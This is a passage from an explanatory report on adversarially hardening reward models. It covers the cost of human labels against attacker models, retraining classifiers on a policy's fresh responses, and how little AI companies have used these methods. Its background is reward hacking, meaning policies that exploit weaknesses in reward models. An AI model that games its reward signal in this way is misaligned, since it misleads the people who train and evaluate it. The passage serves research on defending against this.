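Human labels cost more per pair, though. If an A100-hour costs $2 and one human judgment costs $1, Adv-RM's 448 extra hours would cost as much as 896 judgments, or about 300 pairs with three judgments each. Labelling 1,000 pairs, about as many as Adv-RM adds, would cost more than three times as much as the attacker. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test whether 300 new human-labelled pairs would help more than 1,000 adversarial pairs.

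Wiliński and colleagues got a much better policy when they kept retraining their classifier on the policy's latest responses, which is indirect evidence that those responses are valuable training data. They used a stronger model's answers in place of human labels, so their result is better evidence for training on fresh responses than for using human judgment.

### Use by AI companies

NVIDIA employees developed Adv-RM, OpenAI researchers ran the prover-verifier experiments, and Liang worked on ARES during an internship with Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team. But the ARES experiments repaired public Qwen and Skywork models, and neither the Adv-RM paper nor the ARES paper reports using its attacker to train a released product.

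The experiments were also small by commercial standards. The largest policy trained with any of the six schemes was Gemma-3-12B, which Juneja and colleagues trained with APRM. NVIDIA's researchers attacked the company's 340-billion-parameter reward model, but the reward models they retrained had only 8 billion parameters.
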